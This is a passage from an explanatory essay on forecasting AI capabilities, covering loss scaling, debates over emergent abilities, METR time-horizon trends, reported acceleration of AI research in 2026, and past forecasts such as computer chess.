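Nobody has a settled explanation for why loss follows such a regular curve, but averaging is probably part of it. Loss averages a huge number of predictions involving spelling, grammar, facts, arithmetic and much else, so a sudden improvement in one of these areas barely changes the average.

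Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a theory in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that a network learns separate skills one at a time, starting with the most useful. If the k-th skill reduces loss by an amount proportional to k^−(b+1), the loss left to remove after the network has learned n skills is roughly proportional to n^−b. Loss then follows a power law even though the network learns each skill suddenly. The theory works on artificial problems the researchers built for it, but they found only suggestive evidence in real language models.

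Some skills help a model predict very little text. Suppose only one token in a million depends on one kind of reasoning, and a model's loss on those tokens drops from 3 to zero. The model has gained a new ability, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.000003, far too little to notice on a chart.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes how loss improved smoothly across the GPT-3 family while the ability to add three-digit numbers improved abruptly. Models with 6 billion parameters or fewer got almost every sum wrong. The 13-billion-parameter model got 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%.

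Later that year, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Wei, Tay and colleagues, collected dozens of such cases. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it couldn't have been predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' results. One example is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected the cause was its design, which reads text only from left to right. Chinchilla failed too. Then Google's PaLM, which had the same kind of design but had used several times as much compute, beat chance, so GPT-3 had failed because it was too small.

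### What all-or-nothing scoring explains

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. Their paper, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, points out that a sum counts as correct only if every digit is right. If a task has n steps, and errors at each step are independent, then

chance of completing the task = (accuracy per step)^n

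| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing 10 steps | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | almost zero |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

As accuracy per step rises from 80% to 95%, the score on the ten-step task goes from 11% to 60%. Someone who sees only the task score might think the model had suddenly learned something. On the 100-step task, the same improvement would hardly raise the score, and the apparent leap would come later, as accuracy per step rises from 95% to 99.9%.

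"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" gave models from the GPT-3 family partial credit in arithmetic, based on how many characters had to change to correct each answer. With this scoring, the sudden jumps in performance mostly became gradual improvement. In a large collection of benchmarks, more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit. The paper also made image-recognition networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by using a strict enough scoring rule.

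Small tests can also make a weak ability look absent. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions. When researchers used many more questions, they found that small models could already do arithmetic better than chance.

This explains many published jumps well, but it is less useful to someone forecasting a milestone. Jason Wei replied that a person who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and doesn't care that 37 is close. Similarly, a proof with one false step is invalid, and software that deletes the customer's data on its last step has failed. For achievements like these, the all-or-nothing score is what matters, and it does rise suddenly.

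The formula can still help a forecaster who knows the number of steps and the accuracy per step. At 95% accuracy, a model has an even chance of completing 13 or 14 steps in a row. At 97.5%, it has the same chance of completing about 27, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task it can do. If errors keep halving at a steady pace, that length doubles each time, which resembles the growth METR found in time horizons.

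For the most important milestones, forecasters rarely know how many steps a task will take or how likely a model is to get each one right. Nobody can say, for example, how many steps an undiscovered proof will have. The steps also aren't independent, because an agent that checks its work can recover from a mistake, while an early misunderstanding can spoil everything that follows. Schaeffer and colleagues also found their smoother measures after other researchers had found the jumps, so they already knew which abilities to look at.

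The scoring method doesn't explain every jump in ability. In 2024, Du and colleagues found loss thresholds that remained when they used scores that give partial credit. They also found that models of different sizes did about equally well when their losses were equal. That supports using loss to predict abilities, as long as the models are trained on the same data with the same method.

### Predictions made in advance

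OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss and also its ability to solve the 164 short programming problems in HumanEval. For each problem, OpenAI took the negative logarithm of the proportion of attempts that succeeded. The average of these values fell along a power law as compute rose. OpenAI used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how GPT-4 would do on problems at several levels of difficulty. Most of the predictions were close, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

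The method works only for problems that every smaller model solved at least once in many attempts, because the logarithm of zero is infinite. It can therefore predict when a model will go from solving a problem occasionally to solving it usually, but not when a model will first solve a problem that no smaller model has solved.

In the same report, OpenAI describes a trend that would have led to a wrong prediction. In one task, models had to judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of whether it had paid off. Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 got every question right.

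Average scores are easier to predict than particular abilities. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI used existing results to forecast the scores of models with ten times as much compute. The forecasts missed the average score on a group of hard tasks by about 6 percentage points, and scores on individual tasks by about 18. An 18-point error is smaller than guessing would produce, but it can easily determine whether a model is useful for a job.

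*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used the benchmark scores of about 100 public models instead of training new ones. A few underlying factors accounted for most of the differences between the models, and several abilities that other researchers had called emergent rose along an S-curve as these factors increased. Curves fitted to weaker models predicted the performance of stronger ones well, including GPT-4's performance as an agent. However, both GPT-4 and the agent test already existed when the prediction was made. To use this method for a new ability, researchers first have to devise a test for it and then find models that score a little above zero.

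*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found that models fine-tuned on a task, meaning given extra training on examples of it, began to succeed at a smaller scale than models given only a few examples in their prompts. By varying the number of training examples for small models, the researchers could estimate how large a model would need to be to succeed without fine-tuning. In some cases this worked for models trained with up to four times as much compute, about a year's growth for the largest training runs of the early 2020s.

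*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, a 2025 paper by Lourie, Hu and Cho, re-examined data on 46 tasks and found that performance improved predictably as loss fell in only 18 of them, or 39%. In the others, performance rose suddenly, got worse, or followed no clear pattern. Changing the text used to measure loss, or small details of the test, could make a predictable task unpredictable.

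Krajewski and colleagues at Apple reported better results in December 2025, with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They predicted benchmark accuracy directly from compute instead of from loss, and kept the ratio of training text to model size fixed. The two papers don't necessarily conflict, because a developer who controls the whole training process can keep the training recipe constant, which is usually impossible for an outsider comparing other people's models. Both teams studied ordinary benchmarks, which are much easier than the milestones people most want to forecast.

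### The same loss, different abilities

Pachocki's theoretical reason for treating loss as a measure of intelligence is that predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it well. An ideal code uses one bit for a token with probability 1/2 and three bits for one with probability 1/8, so a model with a lower loss can store the same text in less space. He thinks developers' other methods mostly make use of the intelligence that comes from training a better compressor.

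The early part of his chart fits this view. GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom 10% of candidates on a simulated American bar exam. OpenAI reported that GPT-4, which had a lower loss, scored around the top 10%, although a later reanalysis ranked it lower.

After GPT-4, training loss no longer predicts a model's abilities, because it leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning. In his reply for Anthropic, Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with the models' scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures. The last column of the table adds OpenAI's reported results on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students.

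| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 | 12% |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 | 74% |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 | 92% |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 | 37% |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost identical losses, which suggests that they started from similar base models. But o3 scores 22 points higher on the index and gets nearly eight times as many of the competition problems right. The main difference is that o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. They also use more compute on each answer, so some of the gain comes from thinking for longer.

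GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four and still did worse than both reasoning models. The mismatch between loss and performance was smaller at Anthropic, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Scores on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles designed to be unlike anything in a model's training, show how badly a forecast could have gone wrong. They took four years to climb from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o, according to the benchmark's creator, François Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). In December 2024, a preview version of o3 scored 75.7%. OpenAI had trained it on the benchmark's public examples, and the version released the following April scored only about 53% at its medium setting. Even so, neither the slow rise in earlier scores nor the nearly flat loss curve would have led a forecaster to expect such a jump.

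Faisal quotes Kaplan as concluding that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. GPT-4.5 illustrates the lower bound, since it scored 10 points more than GPT-4o and neither model had gone through the training that produced o1 and o3. There is no upper bound because developers can keep improving a model after pretraining. A capable model could also, in principle, have a terrible loss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov imagines a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, but it could be very good at everything else.

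### Adding what happens after pretraining

The obvious remedy is to forecast the results of reinforcement learning too. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4 mini* says that the company used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as before, and that performance kept improving with compute as it had in pretraining. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) fitted S-curves to the early part of training runs and correctly predicted the later results of a run that used 100,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. They predicted only the model's success on new problems of the kind it was practising, so their results don't show whether its performance on other tasks can be forecast.

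Ivanov measured how much models improve independently of loss. He fitted a simple equation to data from 19 public-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. The equation predicts each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its release date and its base model's loss, and it accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best public-weight models overall.

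Ivanov also adjusted for differences in how models split up text. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that without this adjustment Anthropic's models would look better than OpenAI's because they use more tokens per word. Critics had objected that OpenAI measured loss on code, which recent models see more of in training, but Ivanov got much the same result with web pages as with code.

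His equation describes only 19 models, all of which already existed. All were reasoning models, so the data leave out the largest known change at a fixed loss, between GPT-4o and o3. The equation also uses release date to represent every improvement that came with time, without identifying any of them. Someone could use it to estimate next year's index score, but would still have to work out which abilities go with that score.

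### How much of the threshold remains unknown

Forecasters can sometimes predict abilities that weaker models already show occasionally, so Yudkowsky's claim that nobody can say which abilities will appear at which loss is too strong in these cases. OpenAI's programming forecast is a clear exception to his claim, and fine-tuning experiments can give some warning of a few other abilities. Average scores are even easier to predict.

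His claim is much stronger for an ability that no model has yet shown even once in thousands of attempts, because none of these methods then has any data to work from. Even Pachocki admits, in a passage that Davidmanheim quotes, that he doesn't know which abilities will come next and that developers may not be testing for them yet. According to Cotra and colleagues, loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026, which also leaves less time to run early experiments before the next model arrives.

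Yudkowsky originally assumed only that an ability has a threshold on the loss curve and that people don't know where it is. The comparison between GPT-4o and o3 shows that the threshold also moves as developers improve the later stage of training. At a loss of about 0.90, models scored from 12% to 92% on the same mathematics competition. Bengio and colleagues report that gains increasingly come from this later stage.

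Once a model has shown an ability at a certain loss, a later model from the same company with an equal or lower loss will probably have it too, if its other training is at least as good. But when a model lacks an ability, forecasters can't safely assume that later models will need a much lower loss to gain it, because other training can also add abilities. In early 2024, GPT-4 was poor at competition mathematics. That September, OpenAI announced o1, which did much better after being trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering.

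## Do AI trends hold when methods and pace change?

Reasoning models raised scores at a fixed loss and also changed how fast the best scores rose each year. In 2026, researchers reported two further changes of pace. Extending a trend gives a good forecast only if the rate stays roughly the same or the forecaster can foresee how it will change.

### How the two main trend lines are built

Nguyen and Fithian explain in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR measures how long each task takes a person by typically having engineers make about four timed attempts and averaging the times of the successful ones. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its fitted probability of success is 50%.

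The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate p. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the formula

horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. If β is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of 4 hours and a 99% horizon of just under 10 minutes. The last figure comes from the far end of the curve, where it is least trustworthy. But if β stays the same from model to model, all three horizons double at the same rate.

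The Epoch Capabilities Index needs no human times. Instead, Anson Ho and his colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fit an equation of this form to a large table of benchmark results:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Each AI model has one capability number, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. In an invented example where every slope is 1, model A gets 27% on an easy benchmark and model B gets 73%. The equation puts B two units above A. On a harder benchmark, B gets 12% and model C gets 50%, which puts C two units above B. C is therefore four units above A, although A and C have no benchmark in common. The equation also predicts that C would get 95% on the easy benchmark, which would leave little room to measure better models.

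Steady growth in an ability index like Epoch's corresponds to exponential growth in METR's time horizons. Nguyen and Fithian used METR's data to score AIs on a similar index. After rescaling, their scores almost exactly matched METR's horizons on a logarithmic chart.

### A shrinking doubling time

METR's first estimate, in March 2025, was that AI time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or 4.3 months. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put it at about 3.6 months. The table shows how long an AI with a 16-hour horizon would take at each rate to reach METR's threshold of 167 hours, a month of work.

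| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time from 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold | 24 months |
| Since 2023, revised January 2026 | 4.3 months | 6.9-fold | 15 months |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10-fold | 12 months |

The acceleration is less clear-cut than it looks in the table, because METR changed its tasks along the way. On the original tasks, the doubling time was 196 days for the whole period and 165 days from 2023 onwards. Switching to the January 2026 tasks reduced the second figure to 131 days. So about half of the difference between METR's first two rates came from new tasks and a smaller set of models, and about half from starting the trend later. The new tasks made the trend steeper because they lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4, an earlier model, by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%.

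The November update added much longer tasks and tasks that call for judgement, and AI did worse on these. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to test is part of a researcher's job, so a forecaster predicting when AI research will be fully automated can't assume that the doubling time for programming applies to all of that research.

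### How solid the measurements are

METR's January 2026 task set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and people had completed just five of those under timed conditions. METR estimated how long the rest would take people. Its central estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon on this set was 5 hours 20 minutes, with a 95% interval from under 3 hours to over 12.

Individual results can also change noticeably because they depend on a small number of tasks. A forum post from late 2025, *How to game the METR plot*, counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the best models of the time, so one or two extra successes could noticeably raise a model's measured time horizon. The post also argued that a developer could raise it sharply by training on cybersecurity and machine-learning problems like METR's. Some answers may already be in the training data, since Transformer's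 *Against the METR graph* notes that about a third of the tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplied 97 of METR's original 170, have public solutions.

Repeated attempts at a task add less information than they seem to. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if the attempts were independent, an AI would succeed every time or fail every time on about 60% of tasks. The real figure is 83%. A model therefore reliably solves some tasks at its 50% horizon and reliably fails others, rather than having an even chance on each.

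Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and look the same on METR's chart. They see no reason to assume that difficulty will rise at a steady rate for tasks longer than the 228 they analysed. This affects long forecasts the most, because the longest of the 228 tasks take about 30 hours, far less than the month-long threshold.

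The growth rate of AI time horizons has been less sensitive to measurement error than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans, including tasks that nobody had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect the doubling time. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 changes the date a milestone is reached by a little over four months.

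If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best engineers, the human times for those tasks would be shorter than an ordinary professional would need. That would understate the abilities of recent models and change the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler had no data to check this and asked METR for it.

### The change of pace in 2024

Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 137 that September, and o3 scored 147 the following April. At 6 points a year, that gain would have taken 21 months instead of 7.

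In a separate analysis, Epoch AI looked for the same acceleration in four metrics. It found none in an index built from WeirdML, a programming benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such restricted conditions. If so, the 2024 acceleration came partly from which skills companies chose to train. The other metrics also aren't fully independent evidence, because time horizons and most benchmarks use tasks that a computer can grade, and those tasks suit reinforcement learning best.

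Extrapolating trends had mixed results in 2024. A new method arrived when gains from pretraining were slowing, as expected from the envelope-curve argument. But it also sped up progress, so anyone who had extended the earlier trend would have expected most later achievements to come much later than they did.

### Anthropic's progress since October 2025

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026, interviewing about fifteen people and studying internal data. They concluded in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though they said that 1.3 or 3 times that rate would not surprise them.

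Most of the evidence METR could publish concerns Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises it. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's older scores are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

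Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgement. METR says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

Even the published data points fit more than one trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the data from public models alone could fit a single jump with the release of Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate, but he thinks the unreleased models in METR's graph rule this out. dprkay (2026) replotted the graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos combined with a milder acceleration, to about 1.6 times the earlier rate, also fits well.

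A jump affects forecasts very differently than a faster rate does. In this invented example, an index had been rising by 15 points a year.

| Distance to the milestone | Old rate continues | One jump of 8 points, then the old rate | Rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 24 months | 18 months | 12 months |
| 90 points | 72 months | 66 months | 36 months |

The jump brings every milestone forward by about six months. Doubling the rate of progress halves the wait for each milestone, so the more distant one arrives three years sooner.

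### OpenAI's loss since early 2026

The steepest change is in the loss of OpenAI's base models, where Cotra and colleagues found a sevenfold acceleration from February 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on METR's analysis, gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how the lines are fitted. But neither the Epoch index nor METR's own capability index changed pace at that time.

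Techkoll reports an explanation that three METR researchers offer as a hypothesis. Scores depend on the quality of the base model and on how well the finished model uses a long answer to work through a problem. If most of OpenAI's gains came from better use of long answers during 2024 and 2025, and then from better base models during 2026, the indexes could rise steadily while loss stayed almost flat and then dropped. This would be an envelope curve within a single company. It would also mean that a break in the trend of one input to AI progress need not change the dates of any milestones.

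Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though METR finds the change less clear than OpenAI's. This is partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

### Rival explanations

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of Anthropic's current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But it thinks other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025, and it found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

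If AI really has doubled the pace, it must be helping researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasons. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms, whose growth rates add together. If compute grows at a constant rate c, and algorithms used to improve at a rate s, then doubling the total requires

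new rate of algorithmic progress / old rate = 2 + c/s

This gives 2.5 if compute had been growing half as fast as algorithms were improving, and 3 if the two rates were equal. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which researchers' work and experiments matter equally, and algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of each. To make algorithmic progress two or three times faster without more experiments, researchers would have to work four to nine times faster. She raises this to about ten because researchers find the easiest ideas first, so each further gain takes more work.

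Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which is close to Cotra's figure. The match is encouraging but not strong evidence, because people are poor judges of their own productivity and Cotra's calculation assumes that AI caused the doubling. The calculation shows how much help researchers would need from AI to produce the doubling, but it can't show whether they got that much.

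In a comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* after METR's report, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer nostalgebraist (2024) proposes a less dramatic cause than AI assistance for Anthropic's acceleration. Anthropic may have reached large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI. nostalgebraist points out that each company has sped up once, by about a factor of two, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second, separate acceleration, the leading models should now be improving at about four times the original rate, and they aren't.

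This fits the finding that the acceleration looks smaller when METR includes all developers. But Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before the date METR uses for the change. The explanation therefore works only if Anthropic began this kind of training well before expanding it enough to change the trend. That is plausible, but only Anthropic's compute records could confirm it.

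*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that a backlog of improvements explains OpenAI's loss. OpenAI's trouble scaling up pretraining was widely reported and lasted about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied all the improvements it had saved up, and used computing power it had already bought, so AI assistance needn't have played much part.

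A backlog would make the recent rate a bad guide to 2027. From GPT-3.5 in 2022 to the best model of 2026, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.23, or 0.05 to 0.06 a year. At that average rate, the loss would take 12 to 18 months to fall further to 0.68–0.70, where Pachocki expects new transformative abilities, instead of five or six months at the recent rate.

Finally, part of each break could come from the measurements. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this is true of OpenAI's chart, and that OpenAI concedes it had little unseen text to test on. OpenAI also began splitting text into tokens differently with GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction the switch could have hidden some progress in 2024. That would make the earlier line too flat and exaggerate the contrast with 2026, but it can't explain the steep fall in 2026. At Anthropic, the main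 measurement problem is that models are nearing the top scores on the company's benchmarks.

These explanations can all be partly true, and they lead to different expectations for 2027.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is the main cause |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research | Progress keeps accelerating as AI improves, at every company whose researchers use the best models |
| Reinforcement learning arrived late at Anthropic | Anthropic's index rises at a steady new rate, and gains stay largest on tasks that a computer can grade |
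| OpenAI released a pretraining backlog | OpenAI's loss returns to a slower rate once it has used up the saved improvements |
| Measurement artefact | The breaks shrink when researchers use fresh text, new benchmarks and a consistent way of splitting up tokens |

A company could also test AI's contribution directly by randomly assigning some research projects to use last year's models. It would lose some time on those projects, but would learn far more about AI's contribution than it could from another data point on the trend.

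The cause of the speedup matters to Anthropic as well as to forecasters. As Cotra describes it, the company's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". It requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI was contributing much, and AI automation must be a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. If most of the speedup came from late reinforcement learning, it would not meet the second condition.

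### Two forecasts that the changes tested

Ge and colleagues published their case for a plateau in February 2026. They fitted a single S-curve with a turning point in June 2025, as well as separate curves for base models and reasoning. The base-model curve had its turning point in November 2024. They put the turning point for reasoning at 6 June 2026, after which reasoning should have added less each month.

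The single S-curve had fitted the data better than METR's exponential, with a typical miss of about 5 minutes compared with 18. But measuring misses in minutes gives almost no weight to early models. GPT-2's horizon was two seconds, so a curve could be wrong about it by a factor of a hundred and still miss by only a few minutes. The comparison therefore depended mostly on the newest models, whose true horizons were very uncertain. METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the latest model in the data, ran from 81 to 411 minutes, a range far larger than the S-curve's 13-minute advantage.

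Later results went against the projected plateau. In November 2026, five months after the projected turning point for reasoning, METR was still reporting horizons that doubled every 3.6 months. Ge and colleagues had allowed for this possibility and said they weren't making a rigorous forecast. They were also right that progress in pretraining had slowed, at least at OpenAI. But their curves couldn't predict that it would pick up again, because an S-curve fitted to one method doesn't account for researchers fixing that method.

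The AI Futures Project also underestimated the pace. Its timelines model gave less than a 4% chance to an acceleration like the one METR reported at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic published a closer estimate of at least 1.5 times.

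The acceleration happened even though the AI Futures model gave it only a 4% chance, which is a reason to trust the model less but not to discard it. Suppose someone was 80% confident in that model and thought the only alternative was a rival model that gave the acceleration a 25% chance. After learning that the acceleration had happened, they should be about 39% confident in the AI Futures model. Their confidence should fall less if they doubt the measurement, and METR's own range goes down to 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's forecast. The miss is still informative because the model was built to represent AI speeding up AI research, and it got the speed wrong despite including the right mechanism.

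### When AI drives its own trend

Most of the technologies in the cost studies did little to improve themselves. A solar panel, for example, can't be used to design a better one. If AI does a growing share of AI research, advances in AI will affect the rate of further advances, and the doubling time can change with every doubling.

Suppose the next doubling takes d months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before. The time needed for n doublings is then

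total time = d × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

The table starts from a doubling time of four months.

| Each doubling compared with the last | Time for 3 doublings | Time for 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter | 11 months | 26 months |
| The same | 12 months | 40 months |
| 10% longer | 13 months | 64 months |

Three doublings from a 16-hour horizon give 128 hours, and the three cases differ by about two months on when that happens. Ten doublings give roughly eight years of human work, and the forecast dates differ by more than three years. If each doubling kept taking 10% less time than the one before, the formula would allow infinitely many doublings within 40 months, so something outside the formula would have to stop the process first.

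Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. But her own model also includes diminishing returns. If algorithmic progress grows with the square root of researchers' speed, making researchers ten times faster yields only 3.2 times as much progress. Doubling that progress would require researchers to work at 40 times their original speed, unless companies also bought more compute for experiments. Whether AI can improve fast enough to keep overcoming these diminishing returns is an open question in economics as well as computer science. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a model of this problem in a July 2026 note for METR.

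The trend remains useful for the next few doublings, because a small change in the doubling time has little effect over so short a period. Beyond that, a forecaster needs to know r, which can't be estimated from the present data. METR used different tasks and periods for each of its doubling times of 7, 4.3 and 3.6 months, so the decrease doesn't establish that doublings are getting shorter. To find out, researchers would have to measure several generations of models on one fixed set of tasks, including some too long for the last generation to complete.

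## How past forecasts of AI milestones turned out

People have predicted AI milestones since the 1950s, and many of the dates they gave have passed. Some forecasters guessed, others extended a trend, and a few built detailed models of how much computing power AI would need.

### Guesses without a metric

Herbert Simon predicted in a 1957 talk that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* gives the wording he published with his colleague Allen Newell. Simon based the ten years on his own early programs and his impression of how fast research was moving.

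A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years later than forecast. It is harder to say when a computer fulfilled the forecast of proving an important theorem. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, but mathematicians could reasonably disagree about whether it was important.

The mathematician I. J. Good also expected rapid progress, but the wait he predicted grew from 16 years to about 24. In 1962 he guessed that machines would take over scientific research in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any person in about 1994.

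Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original sources and found that later writers often exaggerate the optimism of the period. In 1970, Life magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it. The first known survey, from 1972, covered 67 computer scientists. About 27% expected machines to reach adult human level within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. The median answer therefore fell between 1992 and 2022.

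Some early researchers thought that a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human thought. Chess gave them something to measure, but progress in chess turned out to be a poor guide to when machines would do everything else. By 1977 John McCarthy, a founder of the field, was saying that AI needed "conceptual breakthroughs" and might take anywhere from five to 500 years, an honest range but too wide to help anyone plan.

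### Chess followed its trend

Forecasters who stuck to chess had a good metric, the Elo rating, which scores players by their results against each other. The gap between two ratings predicts how the players will do:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap / 400))

A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76% of the available points. The world champion's rating also served as a threshold.

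In *ROBOT*, Moravec (1998) charts the ratings of the best chess programs, which rose from 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997, an average of about 46 points a year. He credits a handful of good ideas and especially a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences that machines could explore. That increase is about 23 doublings, so if it explained the whole gain, each doubling added around 80 points.

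In 1986 David Levy, a chess master who wrote about computer chess, extended the trend in computer chess ratings from 1967 to 1985 and predicted that a computer would reach world champion level in 1994. An online discussion, *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), compares this with a 1989 survey of 43 computer scientists and strong players. Their average answer, leaving out those who said never, was 2005. Levy himself said 2014. The milestone came in 1997, so the trend was three years too early, the survey average eight years too late, and Levy's own judgement 17 years too late.

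Robert Hyatt, who wrote the program Cray Blitz, had predicted 2000 in the survey. In 1993 he changed his forecast to between 2010 and 2020, because his program couldn't judge isolated passed pawns, which no enemy pawn can stop but no friendly pawn can defend. It couldn't tell when such a pawn would win the game and when it would lose it. He was right about the weakness, but Deep Blue won in 1997, largely by searching more deeply. Working on a problem every day can make its unsolved details seem more important than they are. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) recall that in January 1988 a reporter asked the champion, Garry Kasparov, whether a computer could defeat a grandmaster before 2000, and he replied "No way". Their machine, Deep Thought, defeated one that November.

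In HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play*, Levy recalls publishing a prediction that the champion would lose in 1997, but he doesn't mention his 2014 answer. Anyone who grades forecasters by the predictions those forecasters remember will probably overrate them.

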